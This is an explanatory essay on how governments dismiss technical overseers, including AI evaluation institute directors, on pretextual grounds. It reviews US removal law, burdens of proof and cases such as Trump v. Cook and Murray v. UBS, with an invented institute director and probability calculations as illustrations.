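# Dismissing technical overseers on false grounds, and how AI oversight bodies can resist it

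## What is a pretextual removal, and who are the technical overseers?

A pretextual removal is a dismissal whose stated reason is not the real one. It can happen to any employee, but it does particular damage when it happens to a technical overseer, a person whose job is to measure, test, audit or investigate and to report findings that others may not want. Examples include an auditor who finds waste in a ministry and a statistician whose figures show unemployment rising before an election. A government that wants to remove such a person because of a finding will rarely admit it, and can instead cite a complaint about the person's conduct or competence.

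Technical overseers now include AI evaluation institutes, which some governments run to test advanced AI models and report on their risks. They also include safety officers at AI companies, who are formally responsible for judging whether a model is safe to train or release. These roles are new, so most of the evidence about which protections work under pressure comes from older institutions: independent agencies, inspectors general, accident investigators, statistical offices and bank supervisors.

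### Who counts, and why they make easy targets

Whether officials count as technical overseers depends on their work, not their title. US inspectors general clearly qualify. Garvey (2021), in *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*, describes their job as detecting waste, fraud and abuse through independent investigations, audits and reviews. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public administration, also qualify. More than 140 states have them, according to *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Other officials do technical oversight as only part of their job. A nuclear commissioner, for example, weighs engineering evidence but also writes rules, and much of the dispute over protecting such officials comes from this mix of duties.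 An elected government has a fair claim to choose who makes policy, but a much weaker claim to choose what a crash investigation finds.

Overseers very often deliver bad news, and people tend to dislike whoever brings it. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on this. In one, a messenger told participants the result of a random draw, and those who heard a bad result found the messenger less likeable, though the messenger had no influence on the draw. Participants did not feel the same dislike for bystanders. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected, and it was associated with a false belief that the messenger meant harm. It was weaker when participants were told that the messenger had kind motives. Rating someone's likeability in a laboratory is very different from a minister deciding to dismiss someone, so the experiments make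 it plausible that such dislike leads to dismissals but do not show how often it does.

Technical overseers' work is also hard for outsiders to judge. If a minister calls a model evaluation sloppy, a journalist who wants to check needs access to the test and probably a specialist to explain it. People can understand a dispute over a hotel bill without either. An accuser can therefore draw attention away from a finding by attacking the work, which hardly anyone can check, or the overseer's conduct, which everyone can follow.

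A dismissal also influences the colleagues who remain. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court left the Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while she contests her dismissal. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in that case that without real limits on what counts as cause, any misstep, past or present, could become "a ready pretext" for removal. He reasoned that knowing this would influence a governor's choice of "what to say and how to vote". Similarly, an evaluator who has watched a superior lose a post after a critical report may soften the next one without being told to. This harm may well be the largest, but it is hard to document because no one can count the findings that staff decide not to write up.

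### The terms on which overseers hold office

Whether an official needs a pretext to dismiss an overseer depends on the terms of the overseer's appointment. US presidential appointees in the executive branch are usually removable at will, meaning for any reason or none, according to *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. A fixed term sets the normal length of an appointment. For-cause protection allows removal only for a sufficient reason, often one listed in a statute. The usual American list is "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Manners and Menand (2021), in *The Three Permissions*, take inefficiency to mean waste and ineptitude, and the other two grounds to mean failure to carry out official duties faithfully, none of which covers reporting an unwelcome result.

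Lawyers disagree about how much a fixed term protects an officer by itself. The Congressional Research Service takes the modern view that a term may discourage a president from dismissing someone but does not prevent it. Manners and Menand (2026), in *The Law of For Cause Removal*, find that early American law treated a term as a guarantee of time in office as well as a limit on it. On their account, for-cause clauses were originally permissions that let the executive dismiss an officer who would otherwise have been entitled to serve the full term. They add that by the early twentieth century, the federal rule gave an officer notice, a hearing and court review if the statute contained both a fixed term and a for-cause clause, but an officer with a for-cause clause and no term could still be removed at will. Whoever is right about the history, a legislature that wants to protect an overseer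 has good reason to include both a fixed term and a for-cause clause.

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service counted 33 US boards and commissions with at least one full-time member whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. Statutes protected the members of 16 of them from removal without cause, including the bodies that investigate chemical accidents and transport crashes and the commission that regulates nuclear power. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended this protection for the heads of most independent agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors the same day and left open whether a president may directly remove officials whom agency leaders appoint.

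For-cause protection gives someone who wants to dismiss an overseer a motive to find a pretext. Someone who can dismiss at will doesn't legally need a reason, but may still use a pretext because the law sometimes forbids particular reasons. In the Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), the school board could have dropped an untenured teacher "for no reason whatever", yet he could still win his job back if the board had dropped him for exercising his right to free speech.

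A stated reason can also be accurate and respectable and still be a pretext. Executive Functions' *Presidential Pretext and the Supreme Court*, an essay from before the Cook ruling, draws this point from a case about the US census. The government said it wanted a citizenship question to enforce voting rights. That purpose could have justified the question, but it was not the true one, and the Court refused to ignore the "disconnect between the decision made and the explanation given".

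### Four dismissals that look alike from outside

In an invented example, the director of an AI evaluation institute holds a five-year term, and the minister responsible for the institute may dismiss her only for cause. She reports that a model fails a safety test. Two weeks later an official accuses her of an expenses error, alleging that three years ago she claimed the same train fare twice. The minister dismisses her and cites the error. An outsider could explain these events in at least four quite different ways.

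The charge could be invented. Suppose she claimed the fare once, and somebody forged the second claim. An honest look at the ledger would settle the matter, provided that someone has the authority to look. *Lying in Wait*, a law review essay by Rothman and Shugart-Schmidt on dismissals by US presidents, argues that judges should not have that authority. A court should decide what "cause" means and whether the alleged act would meet the definition, but it should not examine the evidence, "no matter how obviously false" the allegation. Rothman and Shugart-Schmidt want to balance the right of Congress to structure the government against the right of the President to run it, and they note that Congress can investigate a doubtful charge itself. But Congress may be reluctant to do so when the President's allies hold the majority. And under this approach, a forged claim would serve the minister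 as well in court as a real one, so long as claiming a fare twice counts as cause.

The accusation may also be true but trivial, and used selectively. Suppose she did claim the fare twice, but repaid the money when an accountant noticed, and several senior people in the ministry have made the same mistake and kept their jobs. The ledger would now support the minister, but comparing her treatment with theirs would expose the pretext. The Supreme Court's *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024) involved a similar comparison, although it concerned an arrest and so is only an analogy. A council member in a small Texas city organised a petition against the city manager, and police later arrested her for removing a government record. She conceded that they had legally sufficient grounds. But she had reviewed a decade of charges in the county and found nobody charged over a similar document, and the Court held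 that a survey like hers was permissible evidence. Justice Alito's concurring opinion repeats a simpler example from an earlier case, in which police arrest a vocal critic of theirs for jaywalking.

Faults of this kind are not hard to find, because anyone with a long career has filed many expenses claims, any of which could contain a mistake. Executive Functions describes a hypothetical president who cites the unpaid taxes of a business the official had invested in ten years earlier, or who calls a speech misleading when the real objection is to the policy in it.

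A third possibility is a mixed motive. The director has made dozens of false claims, which would trouble any employer, but the minister is also furious about the report. The teacher in *Mt. Healthy* was in roughly this position. He had made obscene gestures at students and had also told a radio station about the school's new dress code, and the board cited both when it declined to renew his contract. A lower court ordered the board to take him back because the call to the station had played a substantial part in the decision. The Supreme Court thought this went too far, since it could leave an employee better off for having spoken out than if he had done nothing. It wanted to know whether the board would have made the same decision without the call. Similarly, we can ask whether the minister would have dismissed the director over the false claims if the model had passed. The removal is pretextual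 if he would have kept her, but not if he would have dismissed her anyway, even though the report angered him.

Finally, the dismissal may be honest. Auditors began a routine review of expenses before the institute ran its test. They found false claims for large sums, and the minister would have dismissed any director over them. The report happened to come out two weeks before the accusation here too, so the timing alone proves little. If an institute publishes critical findings every month, any dismissal of its director will come soon after a finding that somebody disliked.

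Any workable protection has to allow honest dismissals. Otherwise, a director who learns that auditors are coming could rush out a critical report and use it to avoid being dismissed. The Supreme Court addressed this concern when it wrote that an employee should not be able to use protected speech to stop an employer from assessing a poor record. If an institute cannot remove a dishonest director, nobody will know whether to believe its test results.

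### Removal without dismissal

A minister who cannot find a usable charge against an overseer may still be able to remove them indirectly, which means ending their work without dismissing them. Indirect removal takes at least six forms: forced resignation, non-renewal, loss of access, a budget cut, reorganisation and abolition of the post.

The minister might threaten to expose the director's train fares in the newspapers unless she resigns quietly. Or he might let her term run out and appoint someone else. A director who hopes for a second term will have had that possibility in mind since her first report. The Venice Commission tries to remove this pressure by recommending a single term for ombudsmen, preferably of at least seven years and in any case longer than the mandate of whoever appoints them.

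Loss of access is a particular danger for an AI evaluation institute, because it cannot test a model without access to it. The director can keep her title and salary but have nothing to report. Ombudsmen face a similar problem. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe lists obstacles to obtaining files and information among the pressures on them, along with delayed appointments and unjustified audits and budget cuts. Nadine Mailloux, president of the International Ombudsman Institute, told a United Nations panel that "silent budgetary suffocation" leaves an institution in place but strips it of its function. Her examples are an inquiry the staff cannot finish and a report they cannot publish.

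Reorganisation can be as simple as a transfer. Under *5 U.S.C. § 7543*, a U.S. federal agency can act against a senior executive for failing to accept a directed reassignment, as it can for misconduct or neglect of duty. An agency can therefore order an inconvenient executive into a different job, which stops the oversight work if the executive accepts and gives the agency lawful cause to act if the executive refuses. The bluntest method is to abolish the director's post by closing the institute or folding it into a department, which also ends the protection attached to that post.

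A rule that covers only dismissal does not prevent anyone from sidelining an overseer by other means. It applies when somebody dismisses the office-holder and has to give a reason, which a court or panel can then examine. When a budget is cut or a term expires, there is no dismissal to challenge, and often no stated reason to compare with the real one. Someone other than the minister may also be responsible. A finance ministry sets the budget, a legislature abolishes the post, and an AI company may control access to the model. Each of these acts can also be innocent, since governments do save money and merge offices for ordinary reasons.

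The Venice Commission therefore treats dismissal as one danger among several. Its principles limit removal to a closed list of grounds, essentially incapacity and misconduct, and deal separately with the length of the term, access to documents, the budget and suppression of the office. Under the budget rule, a state may not cut an ombudsman's budget during the financial year unless the cut applies generally to other state institutions, so a reviewer can compare two sets of figures instead of guessing at motives. But the principles are only recommendations, and Mailloux told the panel that there is still no accreditation mechanism to check whether states follow them.

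## How can a false reason for dismissal be proved?

An overseer usually has to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as dates, emails and the treatment of colleagues, to prove that the stated reason for dismissal was a pretext. This evidence often leaves doubt. The outcome then depends on the standard of proof, which sets how much doubt is acceptable, and the burden of proof, which determines which side loses if that standard is not met.

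American law has several standards of proof. The weakest that matters here is substantial evidence, which means enough evidence that a reasonable person might accept the conclusion, even if another would reject it. A preponderance of the evidence means that a fact is more likely true than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a considerably stronger standard, though courts do not attach a percentage to it.

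Courts also divide the burden of proof in two. The burden of production only requires a party to put forward some evidence, which need not be believed at that stage, while the burden of persuasion requires the party to convince whoever decides the facts. A minister who produces a ledger showing two claims for the same train fare has met the burden of production, even if the second claim later turns out to be a forgery.

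The main American tests come from laws on discrimination, free speech, whistleblowing and the civil service. None of them would automatically cover the invented institute director, but a legislature that sets up an AI evaluation institute could choose among them.

### When a court disbelieves the employer

In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court created a three-step test for employees who allege discrimination without direct evidence. The employee first needs only modest evidence, enough to suggest discrimination if the employer gave no explanation. Melvin Hicks, a black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, did this in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) by proving that he was qualified, that his employer had demoted and then discharged him, and that a white man eventually got the post. The employer must then produce evidence of a lawful reason,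 but does not have to prove that it is true. Finally, the employee must prove that the stated reason is false and that discrimination was the real one.

The trial judge found that the reasons Hicks's employer gave for dismissing him were not the real ones, that colleagues had committed worse violations and been treated more leniently, and that his supervisor had manufactured a quarrel to provoke him into making a threat. Hicks still lost, because the judge thought the "crusade to terminate him" might have been personal rather than racial. The Supreme Court approved this reasoning by five votes to four. Justice Scalia wrote that the statute makes employers liable for discrimination, and that giving an unbelievable explanation does not amount to discrimination. The dissenters objected that employees would now have to disprove every innocent motive a judge might find in the record, including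 motives the employer had never put forward.

In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that an employer's false explanation can be enough to prove discrimination. The company said it had fired a 57-year-old supervisor for keeping poor attendance records. He showed that he had kept them properly, and a jury found that the real reason was his age. An appeals court overturned the verdict because it wanted more direct evidence of age bias. The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because an employer is in the best position to give the actual reason, so discrimination may be the most likely explanation left once the stated one is disproved. A jury may therefore infer the forbidden motive from the false reason, but it doesn't have to, and in some cases the inference would be unreasonable.

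What an overseer must prove depends on her terms of office. If the director has for-cause protection and the charge against her is false, the minister had no cause, and she should win without showing why he made the charge. This assumes that a court may examine the facts, which some lawyers dispute. If she serves at will and relies on a law against retaliation, she must also connect the dismissal to her report. The minister could then defend himself by admitting that the expenses charge was a sham and saying that he dismissed her because he disliked her.

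The last step can be demanding. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Brandon Holloway without a trial in *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company*. Holloway alleged that the company had fired him for complaining about race discrimination and about the paperwork for waste shipments. The company cited about $215 of personal spending on a corporate card and breaches of its purchasing rules. Holloway admitted the spending but said that nobody had treated it as grounds for firing until he complained. To win on retaliation, he had to show that he would have kept his job if he had not complained, and the court wanted significant evidence beyond the timing. He had little such evidence. An internal audit had reported a purchasing breach in the same month as his alleged complaints, and he offered only his own impressions to support his claim that colleagues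 were treated better.

The company may well have been honest. But an overseer who had committed a minor fault and had no access to colleagues' disciplinary records could lose the same way to a dishonest one. Holloway's claim under a Louisiana whistleblower law also failed, because he could not prove that the company had broken the law. That requirement would be a serious obstacle for an evaluator who reports that a model is dangerous, since a dangerous model may not break any law.

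Two of the three judges in Holloway's case added that the 1973 test is wrong. Following Justice Thomas, they argued that it makes employees prove too much before trial, and that the discrimination statute lets an employee win even if the stated reason was part of the employer's motive. A law review essay, *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025), predicts that without the test, judges would dismiss far fewer claims early, and more claims would settle or go to trial. The Supreme Court has so far declined to reconsider the test. Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026) reports one refusal in January 2026, and Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* reports another.

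### When the employer must prove it would have acted anyway

The Supreme Court put more of the burden on the employer in the Mt. Healthy case. The teacher had to show that his call to the radio station was a motivating factor in the school board's decision to drop him. The board then had to prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it would have dropped him without the call. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the board could prove this.

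This defence belongs to free-speech law, which suits overseers poorly. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. A director who describes a failed safety test in her official report would therefore need a statute to protect her, though she might have a First Amendment claim if she told a radio station the same thing as a private citizen.

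In 1989, Congress made it easier for civil servants to prove that they were dismissed or otherwise punished for whistleblowing. Congress thought it was too much to require proof that the disclosure was a "motivating" or "substantial" factor in the punishment, so it required whistleblowers to show only that the disclosure was a contributing factor. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Congress later used this contributing-factor test in laws covering airlines, nuclear power, food safety and publicly traded companies, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI has the same two burdens.

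The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Trevor Murray researched mortgage-backed securities for UBS. Regulations required him to certify that his reports were independent and reflected his own views, so his role resembled a technical overseer's. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. The supervisor told him to write what the business line wanted and soon afterwards, a couple of months after giving him a very strong review, recommended either removing him or moving him to a job that required no certification. The trading desk would not take him, and UBS fired him in February 2012. At trial the bank blamed difficult markets and a $2 billion trading loss in London, but the jury found for Murray.

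An appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that Murray did not have to show that anyone bore him ill will. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the dismissal would be unlawful even if the employer had thought Murray might be happier in a job without reporting duties, as long as it acted because of his complaint. To find out whether an employer would have dismissed a worker anyway, without the complaint, a court should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

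UBS worried about innocent employers, and gave the example of a whistleblower whose disclosure drives away a client, leaving the whistleblower with no work to do. The Court answered that the employer in that case has a good defence if it would have cut the job had the client left for some other reason.

In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict again, this time because the trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The majority pointed out that a company might consult its lawyers before firing a whistleblower, in which case the whistleblowing would affect how the dismissal happened without helping to cause it. The majority listed decisions from ten other appeals courts that describe the test in the wording it rejected, but said that none of those courts had considered whether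 that wording was suitable for instructing a jury. Judge Pérez dissented.

According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Murray argued that the ruling would stop whistleblowers from relying on how soon a dismissal followed their report and on what the employer knew. This probably overstates it, since a jury can still infer a real cause from both. The Supreme Court refused to hear his case again on 24 November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, 2025). Almost fourteen years after UBS fired him, Murray had no verdict that stood, even though Congress had designed the legal test to favour whistleblowers.

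### Civil servants and the census question

Most US civil servants who appeal against dismissal start from a better position, because the agency has to prove its charge. Under section 7701(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, the agency needs only substantial evidence if it dismissed the employee for unacceptable performance under the special procedure for such cases, but a preponderance of the evidence if it alleges misconduct. Even if the agency proves its charge, it loses if the employee shows that it acted for a prohibited reason or made a procedural error that affected the result. The state also had to prove its case when the EU's Court of Justice reviewed the suspension of Latvia's central bank governor. The Court annulled the suspension because Latvia had not provided sufficient evidence.

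The lower standard for performance could matter a great deal to technical overseers. A charge of running a sloppy safety test is about performance, unlike a charge of false expenses, which is about misconduct. The agency could win on the sloppy-test charge even if the appeal board thought the test was probably sound, as long as a reasonable person might have thought otherwise. As a safeguard, the agency must first give the employee a chance to improve. Anyone who wants to protect evaluators should still be wary of copying the lower standard, because outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of an evaluation.

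In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court compared the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census with internal documents. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said that the Justice Department requested the question to help enforce voting rights law. The documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his time in office, that his staff had looked for another agency to request it, and that he had approached the Attorney General himself. The Justice Department made its request only after that, and the Court concluded that the stated reason seemed "contrived".

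The challengers won this point without proving what the real reason was, or that it was unlawful. Not having to prove either would greatly help an overseer. But the ruling rested on the duty of agencies to give genuine reasons for their decisions, and it concerned a census form, not a dismissal. The Court also accepted that officials may have further reasons that they do not mention, and that judges should look behind the official file only after a strong showing of bad faith. It only sent the decision back, which left Ross free to try again with an honest reason, but the government gave up with the printing deadline close.

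### The director's case under each test

Suppose the second train fare was a forgery. Under the civil-service rule, the ministry must prove that the director claimed it, so she wins if the panel cannot decide who wrote the entry. The three-step test is riskier for her. The ministry meets its burden of production with the forged ledger, and even after she exposes the forgery, the fact-finder may conclude that the minister disliked her for some other reason. Under the contributing-factor test, she only has to persuade the fact-finder that the report played some part in her dismissal.

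If she did claim the fare twice and repaid it, the civil-service charge is true and she needs a further defence, such as retaliation. Her best evidence is the comparison with her senior colleagues, but she would need the ministry's records to make it, because Holloway's case suggests that her own belief about her colleagues would not be enough. The contributing-factor test puts more of the burden of proof on the ministry, which would have to show clearly that it would have dismissed a director over a repaid train fare even if the model had passed.

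The tests differ most when the motives are mixed. In this example, the overseer made dozens of false claims, and the minister was furious about the report. She has already shown that the report played a substantial part in her dismissal, and the fact-finder then estimates the probability that the minister would have dismissed her anyway. For illustration, "clear and convincing" here means a probability of at least 75%.

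| Probability that he would have dismissed her anyway | She must prove that he would not have | He must prove that he would have, by a preponderance | He must prove that he would have, by clear and convincing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | She wins | She wins | She wins |
| 50% | He wins | She wins | She wins |
| 60% | He wins | He wins | She wins |
| 90% | He wins | He wins | He wins |

The first rule applies to retaliation in Holloway's case, the second is the Mt. Healthy defence, and the third is the whistleblower rule. Moving the burden from her to him changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. Raising the standard of proof changes it across a much wider range, from just over 50% to 75%.

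Under the strictest rule, some ministers who dismiss a dishonest director for entirely proper reasons will lose because their records are thin and leave a panel only 65% sure of their case. A minister can reduce this risk by having auditors record what they found and when, so the rule also gives honest employers a reason to keep good records.

Under the approach in the census case, she would ask for the ministry's emails. If they show that the minister wanted her out before anyone had looked at her expenses, and that he asked his staff to find a reason, she could win even if she had claimed the fare twice. Winning would not necessarily get her job back.

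### What counts as evidence of a pretext

Lawyers look first at how soon the dismissal followed a complaint. UBS fired Murray about a month after his second complaint, and his supervisor had praised him shortly before that complaint. Timing proves little when an overseer reports constantly, because any dismissal will come soon after a report. A minister can also wait six months so that the dismissal seems unrelated to the report.

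Changes in the stated reason for a dismissal are often revealing. If a ministry first cites a director's expenses, then their management style, and then a reorganisation, it may be looking for whichever reason will hold up. But the reasons can also change innocently, because several people usually contribute to a dismissal and each may remember a different reason, or because new facts come out afterwards. Nor does a consistent explanation prove honesty, since a careful liar will keep to one reason.

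Unequal treatment was Hicks's strongest evidence, and it convinced the judge that the stated reasons were false. This kind of evidence depends on finding comparable people. A ministry could reasonably expect more honesty over money from a director who signs off the budget than from a junior analyst. A new minister may also be stricter with everyone than the last one was. And a small institute may have had only two or three directors in its history, none of whom ever filed a doubtful claim.

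Skipping the usual procedure suggests that somebody feared what it would reveal. However, new bodies often have no settled procedure, and an employer who suspects a serious leak may have good reason to act within hours. A long disciplinary record does not prove that a dismissal was fair either. Hicks's employer suspended, reprimanded and demoted him within a few months of a change of management, and then discharged him. On paper this looked like patient discipline of a bad employee.

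The best evidence of a false reason is probably a decision made before the inquiry, because the inquiry cannot have led to it. The government lost the census case because of the order of events. But an early decision can have an innocent explanation. The minister may have seen the auditors' ledger, reached a sound conclusion and ordered the inquiry as a formality. Or he may have promised on television to fire the director, and an independent panel may then have reviewed the evidence afresh and agreed.

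An employer's bad judgement does not by itself prove that the stated reason was false. In *Ash v. Tyson Foods, Inc.* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an older principle that an employer who misjudges applicants' qualifications is not liable for that alone, although the mistake may help to show a pretext. A minister could sincerely believe a poor criticism of a safety test, so it would help to know whether he asked anyone competent before he acted on it.

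A fact-finder also should not count each of these signs as separate proof, because they can have the same innocent cause. A minister hurrying to deal with a suspected leak, for example, may act soon after a report, skip the hearing and announce the result early.

### Illustration: forty searches for a fault

Suppose that someone who wants to remove the director orders 40 separate searches of her past: old expenses claims, tax returns, job applications, conference travel and so on. Each search has a 5% chance of finding a usable fault. The chance that a single search finds nothing is 0.95, so if the searches are independent, the chance that all 40 find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 13%. The chance of finding at least one fault is

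1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

A real fault can therefore still be a pretext for dismissal. If a search this wide would find fault with most people, finding fault with the director is weak evidence that she is worse than her colleagues, and it does not show why the search began.

The numbers are invented, and the assumption of independence matters, because someone who is careful with expenses is probably careful with taxes too. Suppose that half of all directors are careful, with a 1% chance of a fault per search, and half are careless, with a 9% chance. The average chance is still 5%, but 40 searches would now find a fault in about 33% of the careful directors and 98% of the careless ones, or about 65% overall. In this version a fault is some evidence that a director is careless, but about a third of the careful directors would still lose their posts.

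A court or panel should ask how the fault came to light. A routine audit that covers every senior official in the same way, on a date fixed before the report, deserves much more trust than a private search of one person's history. The court or panel should be able to find out who ordered the search, when it began, how many places were searched and whether anyone else was investigated.

### Illustration: how sure should the decision-maker be?

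A simple calculation connects the standard of proof to the cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the director committed misconduct serious enough for dismissal. Let *W* be the cost of wrongly removing her if she did not, and *R* the cost of wrongly keeping her if she did. Dismissal has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and keeping her has an expected cost of *p* × *R*. Dismissal is the cheaper choice only if

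*p* > *W* / (*W* + *R*).

If wrongly removing a director is as bad as wrongly keeping a dishonest one, the threshold for dismissal is a 50% probability of misconduct, which is the preponderance standard. Suppose instead that a wrongful removal does 9 units of harm, because it also frightens the remaining evaluators, and wrongly keeping a dishonest director does 3. The threshold rises to 9/12, or 75%. At a 60% probability of misconduct, the expected harm is 3.6 from dismissing her and 1.8 from keeping her, so she should stay. At 80%, the figures are 1.8 and 2.4, which favors dismissal.

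The formula can also give a low threshold. If she is accused of selling access to unreleased models, *R* might be 12 and *W* only 3, which gives a threshold of 20%. Few people would want to end a career on a one-in-five suspicion. A better response is one the formula leaves out, such as suspending her on full pay for a few weeks while someone independent investigates.

The formula also leaves open who should choose the numbers. A minister who wants the director gone will naturally put a high value on *R*. This is a reason for the legislature to fix the standard before anyone knows whose job is at stake. And *p* depends on the evidence people bring, so a one-sided search can push it over any threshold.

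The formula does not include motive. A panel could be certain that the director made the false claims and correctly conclude that she deserved dismissal, even though the minister would have ignored those claims if the model had passed. Her successor would still have reason to wonder whether directors are dismissed when a model fails.

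## What does "for cause" require, and who decides whether it is met?

A law that allows dismissal only "for cause" leaves open how bad the conduct must be and who decides whether it happened. Under the Federal Reserve Act, governors of the US central bank serve 14-year terms "unless sooner removed for cause by the President". No president had tried to dismiss a governor until August 2025, when President Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook.

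Governors set interest rates as well as supervising banks, so technical oversight is only part of Cook's job. But her case resembles the invented director's because the President wanted lower interest rates and gave an unrelated reason for dismissing her.

### From accusation to dismissal in five days

President Biden appointed Cook in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted on social media a letter to the Attorney General accusing her of mortgage fraud. According to Justice Thomas's account of the allegation in the Supreme Court case that followed, Cook took out a $203,000 mortgage on a Michigan property in June 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, and agreed to make it her principal residence for at least a year. Fourteen days later she took out a $540,000 mortgage on a Georgia property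 and made the same commitment. Lenders often charge less for a mortgage on a main home, and falsely claiming to live in one can be a federal crime. Cook denies the accusation. Prosecutors had filed no criminal charges by mid-October 2026 (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*).

Less than half an hour after Pulte's post, Trump wrote "Cook must resign, now!!!" and linked to a news article about the letter. Two days later he told reporters he would fire her if she did not resign. On 25 August he sent her a dismissal letter, calling it "inconceivable" that she had been unaware of her first commitment when she made the second. He wrote that, at a minimum, she had shown gross negligence in financial dealings, which called into question her trustworthiness as a financial regulator.

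Trump demanded Cook's resignation before anyone had asked her for an explanation. That is some evidence that he had made up his mind early, but an honest president could have read the two mortgage commitments and thought that no explanation would be adequate.

Cook sued three days after the letter. On 9 September 2025 a district court ordered the Federal Reserve to keep her in office during the lawsuit. The judge thought that "cause" covered only what an official does in office, and that the Constitution entitled Cook to notice and a hearing. An appeals court left the order in place, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend it. On 29 June 2026 the Court refused by five votes to four.

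The justices did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud. They had to judge whether the government was likely to win on its legal arguments, and nobody had yet put even the mortgage documents into the court record.

### What the Court required

The government argued first that the President alone could determine "cause", though it accepted that a court could step in if a president gave no cause at all. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court majority, replied that a judge cannot tell whether a president has given a cause without deciding what "cause" means. Apart from impeachment, only the President may decide to remove a governor, but courts may review whether the law allows the reason. Roberts found support for this in the common law, older rules made by judges, as far back as an English case of 1615.

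The government argued that "cause" covered any concern about an official's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence," but not a mere disagreement over policy. Cook argued that it covered only poor performance in office or ineligibility for the post, which would have ruled out anything she did in 2021. The Court rejected both definitions and set "a substantial threshold." The considerations it named were how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it is connected with the official's duties. The majority did not limit "cause" to conduct in office, so the mortgages could still count against Cook.

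Roberts took his main contrast from an 1879 New York case. A charge against an official may really imply "an unfitness for the place", or it may be a way to get a "more congenial" replacement. He wanted a high threshold because he was worried about a "ready pretext". If any misstep were enough, nobody would need to invent a charge, because almost every official has made a mistake.

The forty searches of the director's past show how much the threshold can matter. With a 5% chance of a usable fault in each search, the chance of finding at least one was about 87%. Suppose that only one in ten of those faults is serious enough to count as cause. Each search now has a 0.5% chance of success, and the chance of finding something in forty searches falls to

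1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 0.18, or about 18%.

Under this test, a minister probably could not justify dismissing a director over one train fare claimed twice and repaid, but probably could over dozens of false claims if the director controls the institute's budget.

Roberts contrasted unfitness with the wish for a congenial replacement, but he did not explain what a court should do when both are present. A president who wants a more agreeable governor may also discover that the current one has committed a serious fraud. Roberts's wording could mean that real unfitness is enough, whatever else the President wanted, or that a court should also ask whether the charge is the true reason for the removal.

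He also tied the threshold to the Federal Reserve's history. The Fed sets its own budget, private banks own its regional branches, and both actual and apparent independence matter to its work. If a legislature wrote only "for cause" into the law for a new AI evaluation institute, a court might set a lower threshold.

The Court decided the case on procedure. In 1901 and 1903 it had written that "notice and hearing are essential" before removing an officer with a fixed term, and Roberts concluded that Congress had this rule in mind when it created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Cook was therefore entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The government suggested that the President's social media post had given her notice. Roberts answered that the post neither set out the charge clearly nor invited a reply.

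But the hearing can be modest. Roberts wrote that Cook had no right to a trial or a meeting with the President, and that an exchange of documents could be enough. He required only a chance to answer "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal". He added in a footnote that the President was free to try again.

The Court also held that judges may order interim reinstatement. The government argued that a wrongly dismissed governor could at most collect back pay when the case ended. Roberts objected that, because lawsuits are slow, a president could then keep a governor out of office for a very long time without good cause. He said that certain courts historically could not make a final ruling on who holds an office, but could issue a temporary order protecting the person already in it.

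To get such an order, an official must show, among other things, that she is likely to win. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) contrasts Cook's case with *Trump v. Wilcox*, which concerned one official from the labour relations board and another from the board that hears civil servants' appeals. The Supreme Court kept both out of office while they sued. It thought the government was likely to show that their agencies exercised considerable executive power, and it wanted to avoid the disruption of repeated removals and reinstatements.

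For an overseer, being reinstated while the case is pending may matter more than winning it years later. A safety test of a new AI model is useful only while somebody can still act on the results, and back pay does not make up for a report that was never written. But interim reinstatement can also keep a dishonest official in post for months, with access to confidential material. A court could reduce that risk by deciding quickly or by restricting the official's access to material the charge concerns.

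### "Inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance"

Many American statutes list inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as the grounds for removal, instead of using the word "cause". No justice in Cook's case defined the three grounds individually. The Supreme Court came closest when it referred to a 1903 Maryland decision, which treated inefficiency and incompetency as examples of what disqualifies someone from office.

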